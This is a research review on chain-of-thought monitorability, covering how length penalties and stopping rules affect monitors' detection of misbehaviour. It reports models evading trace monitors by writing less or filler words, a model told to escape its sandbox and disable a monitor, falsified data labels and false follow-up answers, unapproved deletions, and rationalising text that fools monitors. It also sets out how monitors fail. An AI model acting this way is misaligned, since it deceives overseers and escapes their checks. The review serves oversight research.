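Reinforcement learning also changes traces when the reward doesn't depend on length. Guan and colleagues measured monitorability throughout the training of OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max. In both runs, it rose at the start and then mostly held steady, though it dipped considerably midway through Codex Max's training. These changes largely followed the number of thinking tokens. On two sets of questions with hints, monitorability fell during o3's training, probably because the model had begun to think less about those questions.

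Researchers also trained a model the size of o4-mini to be hard to monitor, giving it extra reward when its trace made its later actions difficult to predict. Monitorability fell sharply, mainly because the model wrote far less. Trace length levelled off midway through training, but monitorability kept falling, and some traces consisted of a single filler word such as "Weasel". These results make a sudden fall in trace length worth investigating, although a short trace doesn't mean that the model is trying to be obscure.

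In another run, training penalized any mention of three topics, including cheating. Monitorability fell slightly on impossible programming tasks and hardly changed elsewhere. The effect may have been small because the topics seldom came up during training. Length penalties on mathematics problems may have little effect for the same reason, since a model has few chances to learn to hide a hint while solving them.

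Longer traces don't always come with better monitorability during training. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, trained two small models on different kinds of data without a length penalty. G-mean² typically rose quickly in the first 300 steps, then levelled off or fell slightly. Training on mathematics alone raised G-mean² by 0.11 at first, then lowered it by 0.04. Training on all the data, including exercises in following detailed instructions, raised it by 0.15 and then by another 0.09. Letting the models write longer responses during training improved their performance but seemed to limit the gain in monitorability.

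Xiong and colleagues link the gains mainly to models responding in narrower, more predictable ways and paying more attention to the prompt. Their results also reveal a limitation of the study by Lewis-Lim and colleagues, which compared each trained model with the original but not with one trained on the same mathematics problems without length pressure. Training on mathematics changes monitorability by itself, so some of the differences they measured may come from that training rather than from the pressure to be brief.

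### Changes in what the model does

Training for brevity can also change how often a model behaves badly in the first place. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?*, compared shortened models with their originals on 400 harmful requests (HarmBench) and on harmful tasks for agents (AgentHarm). They also asked questions that the supplied text didn't answer, to see whether the model would admit this. The results for Qwen3-8B were:

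| Method | Safe responses to harmful requests | Harmful agent tasks completed | Admits the question has no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.8% | 55.5% | 75.8% |
| L1 (exact target) | 58.8% | 61.7% | 79.0% |
| "Be concise" in the prompt | 63.0% | 52.0% | 73.4% |
| TokenSkip (removes tokens) | 65.3% | 54.3% | 75.0% |
| DPO (trained to preserve safety) | 65.0% | 55.4% | 75.0% |

L1 changed the models' behavior in ways that a good mathematics score wouldn't show. It made one model less safe on both harmful-request tests but better at admitting that it couldn't answer. On a 1.5B model, it left safety almost unchanged and lowered the rate of such admissions from 51.0% to 34.6%.

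Simply asking Qwen3-8B to be concise lowered its share of safe responses by nearly six points, so retraining may not be responsible for the whole decline under L1. The method that Zeng and colleagues designed to preserve safety, a form of preference training called DPO, shortened traces on reasoning tests by only 19.3%, so its milder effects may come as much from the smaller cut as from the safety training. On another 8B model, it raised the share of safe responses from 71.5% to 82.2%, which shows that shortening traces doesn't have to make a model less safe.

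Brevity can encourage shortcuts too. The two researchers who retrained Qwen3-4B gave it a 2,500-token text with one spelling mistake and asked it to count the errors. The original model checked word by word and was right 94% of the time. The trained model was right 84% of the time, and in half of its failures it had checked whole paragraphs at once, which a monitor could see in the trace. But the length penalty also caused a fault that a judge couldn't predict from the trace. When the trained model had to return a full file of code after a small change, it made all the essential changes but often left out later parts of the file that needed no editing.

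### What holds up across the studies

A trace that training has shortened by half or more can still reveal what influenced the answer. Both the sycophancy results and the rise in admissions of dependence under a different reward show this. A moderate length penalty on mathematics is therefore unlikely to automatically teach a model to conceal its reasons.

The evidence that very heavy compression hides some influences on a model's answers is weaker but still worrying. It comes mainly from L1 with a 512-token target and from toy tasks. The risk seems greatest when a model can justify its answer without mentioning the influence. The general fall in faithfulness is harder to interpret, because it mostly reflects less consistent answers and because L1 also made the models worse at mathematics.

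Developers may be able to counteract some of the loss of faithfulness. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) reports that adding a faithfulness term to the fine-tuning objective generally makes traces more faithful than standard fine-tuning, and that an efficiency term generally removes wasted steps. But rewarding particular content in a trace is also risky, because a model may learn to write what scores well.

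None of these experiments covers the case that matters most for oversight, in which a capable agent can cheat during training and every extra token lowers its reward. Leaving out an admission of cheating would then directly raise the agent's reward. Lewis-Lim and colleagues considered testing monitorability on long agent tasks with a hidden harmful goal, but even 32B models couldn't complete those tasks reliably enough. The developers of the leading models have agents that can, and they could compare training runs with and without a length penalty.

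## How should a stopping rule count the monitor's need for the trace?

The stopping calculation weighs the accuracy that further thinking adds against the cost of its tokens. It leaves out the monitor's need for the trace, so a rule based on this calculation will end a trace once the answer stops improving, even if the model was about to write down that it had cheated. Metareasoning theory allows an extra term for this need. The term below is an illustration with invented numbers, and we know of no stopping rule that uses it.

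### Adding detection to the calculation

value of continuing = *F* − *S* − λ*K* + *pH*(*D*′ − *D*)

As before, *F* is the finishing accuracy, *S* is the stop-now accuracy and λ*K* is the penalty for the remaining tokens. *p* is the probability that the model misbehaves in this run, and *H* is the harm that catching it prevents, in units of one correct answer. *D* is the chance that the monitor detects misbehaviour if the trace ends now, and *D*′ is the chance if it continues.

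Suppose continuing raises accuracy from 0.80 to 0.83 and uses tokens worth 0.04. Without the last term, the value of continuing is −0.01, so the model should stop. Now suppose the model misbehaves in one run in a hundred, each detection prevents harm worth ten correct answers, and the longer trace raises detection from 0.60 to 0.85. The last term adds 0.01 × 10 × 0.25 = 0.025, which brings the value to 0.015, so the model should continue.

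| Effect of the longer trace | Monitoring term | Value of continuing |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rises from 0.60 to 0.85 | +0.025 | +0.015 |
| Detection stays at 0.60 | 0 | −0.010 |
| Detection falls to 0.55 | −0.005 | −0.015 |
| Detection rises to 0.85, but misbehaviour rises from 1% to 3% | −0.005 | −0.015 |

In the second row, the extra text contains no evidence, perhaps because the model only rechecks a sum, so the decision changes back to stopping. Detection would have to rise above 0.70 to justify continuing. The last row also accounts for the chance that further thinking may give the model time to come up with a cheat. The harm that escapes the monitor is 0.01 × 0.40 × 10 = 0.040 if the model stops and 0.03 × 0.15 × 10 = 0.045 if it continues.

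False alarms matter too. If longer traces led the monitor to flag three more innocent runs in every hundred, and reviewing each flag took time worth one correct answer, the loss of about 0.03 would outweigh the gain from better detection.

The gain in detection is the hardest quantity to estimate, because nobody seems to have measured how much detection suffers when a trace is cut. Tests of GPT-6 Astra give some reason to expect a gain. OpenAI told the model to escape its sandbox, the restricted environment where it runs code, and disable a monitoring process while it worked on ordinary coding tasks. At higher effort, Astra less often evaded a monitor that read only the trace, apparently because it still tended to mention the secret task when it wrote more.

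But a stopping rule that allows more thinking can't make the model write more or put its plans in the trace. When OpenAI told Astra to attack a decoy system and mentioned that a monitor was reading its trace, the model wrote far less. Some successful attacks at the highest effort levels contained no thinking. Monitors that also read the tool calls caught all of these attacks.

### A smaller model at higher effort

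An operator can also get a more revealing trace by changing the model. OpenAI pretrained a family of models with compute spanning two orders of magnitude, then used reinforcement learning to train them all on the same mathematics, science and coding tasks. It ran each model at several effort levels and compared how easy the models were to monitor at the same level of capability, measured as the average pass rate on three benchmarks.

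A smaller model at higher effort could roughly match a larger one at low effort while being easier to monitor, but it used more compute in total. Using that compute for more effort from the larger model would have given slightly better answers, and OpenAI calls this loss in quality a "monitorability tax". The smaller model is probably easier to monitor because a larger model does more computation for each token, so more of its thinking can happen without appearing in the text.

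Suppose the switch lowers accuracy by 0.01, adds compute worth 0.01, and raises detection from 0.60 to 0.85. With the same *p* and *H* as before, the formula gives the operator a net gain of 0.005.

OpenAI trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one didn't fit the trend well. The capability tests resembled the training tasks, and the comparison left out how long users had to wait. Still, this is the best-supported measure considered here, and an operator can adopt it without any stopping rule.

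### Questions after the answer

Another option is to ask the model follow-up questions, as OpenAI did, with the original prompt, trace and answer still in context. The questions targeted what the monitor was looking for, such as "Did you do something sketchy?" On average across four reasoning models, they helped the monitor, especially when the original reasoning effort was low. Repeating the question and showing the monitor the reasoning from every reply helped further.

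This suits an operator who wants short traces, because only runs that look suspicious need the extra thinking. A user who asked for information can already have the answer before that thinking starts. Much of the benefit came from the reasoning behind the replies, so the operator should leave the model enough tokens to think about the question.

OpenAI calls these results preliminary and tried only a few kinds of question. The low-effort traces in its test were short but finished, so the benefit for traces cut off by software is untested. Models may also lie. When Apollo Research tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, the model falsified data labels in a few runs and, in answering some follow-up questions, repeated its false claims or withheld a correction. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found that models understate their harmful behaviour when asked how they would act in a situation described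 abstractly. This test is harder because the model has no record of its own reasoning to consult.

### Reading activations as well as text

A monitor that reads activations may need less of the trace. *Catching rationalization in the act* (2026) trained probes to detect when a hint had motivated a model's answer. Before the model wrote any reasoning, the probes did about as well as GPT-5-nano, a small model, did after reading the full trace. Truncation can't remove this early evidence, because it is in the activations before the trace begins. Probes applied after the reasoning did better.

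Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, studied models that reason in a few internal states instead of words, leaving no readable trace. Across these and ordinary reasoning models, probing the activations at the answer was the most consistently accurate way to detect reliance on a hint. The models had only about a billion parameters, and the researchers had trained them to exploit hints. On unfamiliar material, detection stayed accurate in mathematics but got worse on common-sense questions.

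Probes could share their computation with a stopping rule. Boppana and colleagues used probes to end traces early, but those probes predict which option the model will choose, not whether it is cheating. An operator would need a second probe for misbehaviour and would have to test it on cut traces, which none of these studies did.

Such a test should compare probes with simple baselines. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, trained probes to recognise steps in a model's security analysis, and classifiers that read only the text did just as well. In *A False Average* (2026), input length alone gave some indication of which programming solutions were cheats, scoring 0.67 where chance is 0.5. A probe that partly relies on length could fail when a stopping rule changes trace length.

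### Letting stopped traces run on

After giving users the answers from stopped traces, an operator could let the model continue a random sample of those traces. A monitor would read both versions of each sampled trace. If it flagged many more of the continued versions, the stopping rule would be removing useful evidence.

We know of no published test of this kind of audit, though Zhou and colleagues used similar continuations to measure accuracy. If finishing a trace uses tokens worth 0.04, finishing 2% of the stopped traces adds only 0.0008 per request, plus the compute the monitor uses to read them.

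However, the sample would have to be large. If 1% of runs involve misbehaviour, auditing 2,000 traces yields about 20 cases. A detection rate of 60% measured on 20 cases has a standard error of 11 percentage points. Reducing that to 5 points requires 96 cases, or about 9,600 audited traces. An operator could reach 96 cases sooner by adding tasks designed to tempt the model into cheating.

A continuation shows what the model might have written next, which may not be the reasoning behind the answer the user received. Sampling several continuations would show how much they vary. An agent's continuation must run in a copy of its environment, or the audit could send a second email or delete a real file.

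### What an evaluator should record

A monitor's detection rate can be misleading if the model was allowed to think for longer in the test than it is in use. An evaluator should record at least the following, shown here with invented entries.

| | Test | Production |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking limit | 8,000 tokens | 2,000 tokens |
| Share of traces that hit the limit | 10% | 60% |
| Detection in finished traces | 90% | not measured |
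| Detection in cut traces | 50% | not measured |
| What reached the monitor | raw trace, tool calls, answer | summary, tool calls, answer |
| Monitor's own token limit | 4,000 | 500 |

If misbehaving traces hit the limit as often as others, overall detection in the test is 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 50% = 86%. With 60% of traces cut, the same two rates give 66%. The true figure would probably be lower, because a limit of 2,000 tokens cuts traces earlier than one of 8,000. Someone who knew only the overall 86% couldn't adjust it for a larger share of cut traces. The evaluator should also report false alarms separately for cut and finished traces, because g-mean² depends on false alarms as well as detection.

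The entry for what reached the monitor should record what actually arrived, because reasoning can go missing even when no stopping rule cuts it. When the UK AI Security Institute tested Astra, up to 80% of the reasoning summaries were missing on long simulated cyberattacks. A monitor that relied on those summaries would often have had no reasoning to read.

The monitor's own token limit matters because many monitors are reasoning models. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) limited such monitors to 16 tokens, which they spent entirely on hidden reasoning, so they returned no verdict. With 500 tokens, they classified almost every case correctly. If a system treated a missing verdict as "safe", the 16-token limit would let every attack through.

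The record also needs a baseline that doesn't use the trace. In one test by Li, Ma and colleagues, a monitor correctly judged in all 22 cases whether a false appeal to authority had changed a model's answer. But a rule that looked only at the final answer did equally well, so the test didn't show that the trace helped.

Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, recommend that developers publish how often harmful behaviour evades the monitor and how much reading the trace improves monitoring over watching actions alone. They also recommend disclosing important differences between the monitoring setup tested and the one in use. A tighter thinking limit in production is clearly such a difference. They reviewed OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and found that none had published all five recommended indicators, though at least one developer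 had published each indicator.

### Cost and delay

Serious misbehaviour may be too rare to justify longer traces in ordinary use. OpenAI simulated 54,218 internal coding tasks with Astra, and its monitor flagged 34 of them for actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval. If we use that rate of 0.06% as *p* and keep the other numbers from the first example, continuing is worthwhile only if each detection prevents harm equivalent to about 64 correct answers. Stopping a deletion could easily meet that threshold, but catching a false claim in a homework answer would not. The rate is approximate, since some flags may be wrong and the monitor may have missed other cases.

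Reading the trace also uses compute. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports a "significant compute cost" for monitoring all of Astra's tool use by outside customers. The delay from monitoring matters most for agents, because a monitor meant to prevent an action has to finish reading before the agent takes it. Follow-up questions and audits can wait, but then they can only reveal harm that has already happened.

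### Longer traces can mislead the monitor

More text can also make detection worse. *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (2025) gave a monitor a set of principles and a model's answer, with or without the reasoning behind it. Sometimes the monitor correctly flagged a violation from the answer alone but accepted the same answer after reading the model's justification. This became more common as training taught the model to rationalise.

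Length is a problem for some monitors even when nobody is trying to persuade them. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested seven monitors on agent sessions of 2 to 64 turns. Two were nearly perfect on short sessions but barely better than chance on long ones, and their scores on short sessions did not predict the drop. Length is presumably a problem for human reviewers as well, because they get tired.

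A monitor may also be unable to judge what it reads. Li, Ma and colleagues gave a panel of three OpenAI models some code, another model's security analysis of it, and the reference answer. All three accepted a claim that hidden null characters would cause a memory overflow, which was impossible because every function involved stops at the same character. Of 34 incorrect analyses from three models, the panel labelled only 4 as incorrect. Li, Ma and colleagues warn that developers who blame the trace for such failures may make it longer when the problem is the monitor.

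One possible safeguard is to have one monitor read only the actions and another read everything, and to investigate when they disagree. Guan and colleagues suggest studying such combinations, after finding a few cases where text in a model's final response fooled their monitors.

### Text written to reassure

The monitoring term would be dangerous as a training reward. A developer who rewarded a model whenever its trace made the monitor more confident would reward reassuring text, true or not. The model could learn to write "I will follow the rules and leave the tests alone" and then tamper with the tests. Using the term only to set thinking limits avoids this incentive, provided the monitor's verdicts don't influence training.

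*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes a training method that makes traces easier to monitor. The method doesn't use any monitor's verdicts or labels for bad behaviour, so the model has no particular monitor to learn to evade. It substantially restored monitorability in models that earlier training had made harder to monitor, including some trained to compress their reasoning, and it also improved monitorability in models without that earlier training. A developer who combined this method with a stopping rule would still need to check that the text useful to a monitor comes before the cut.
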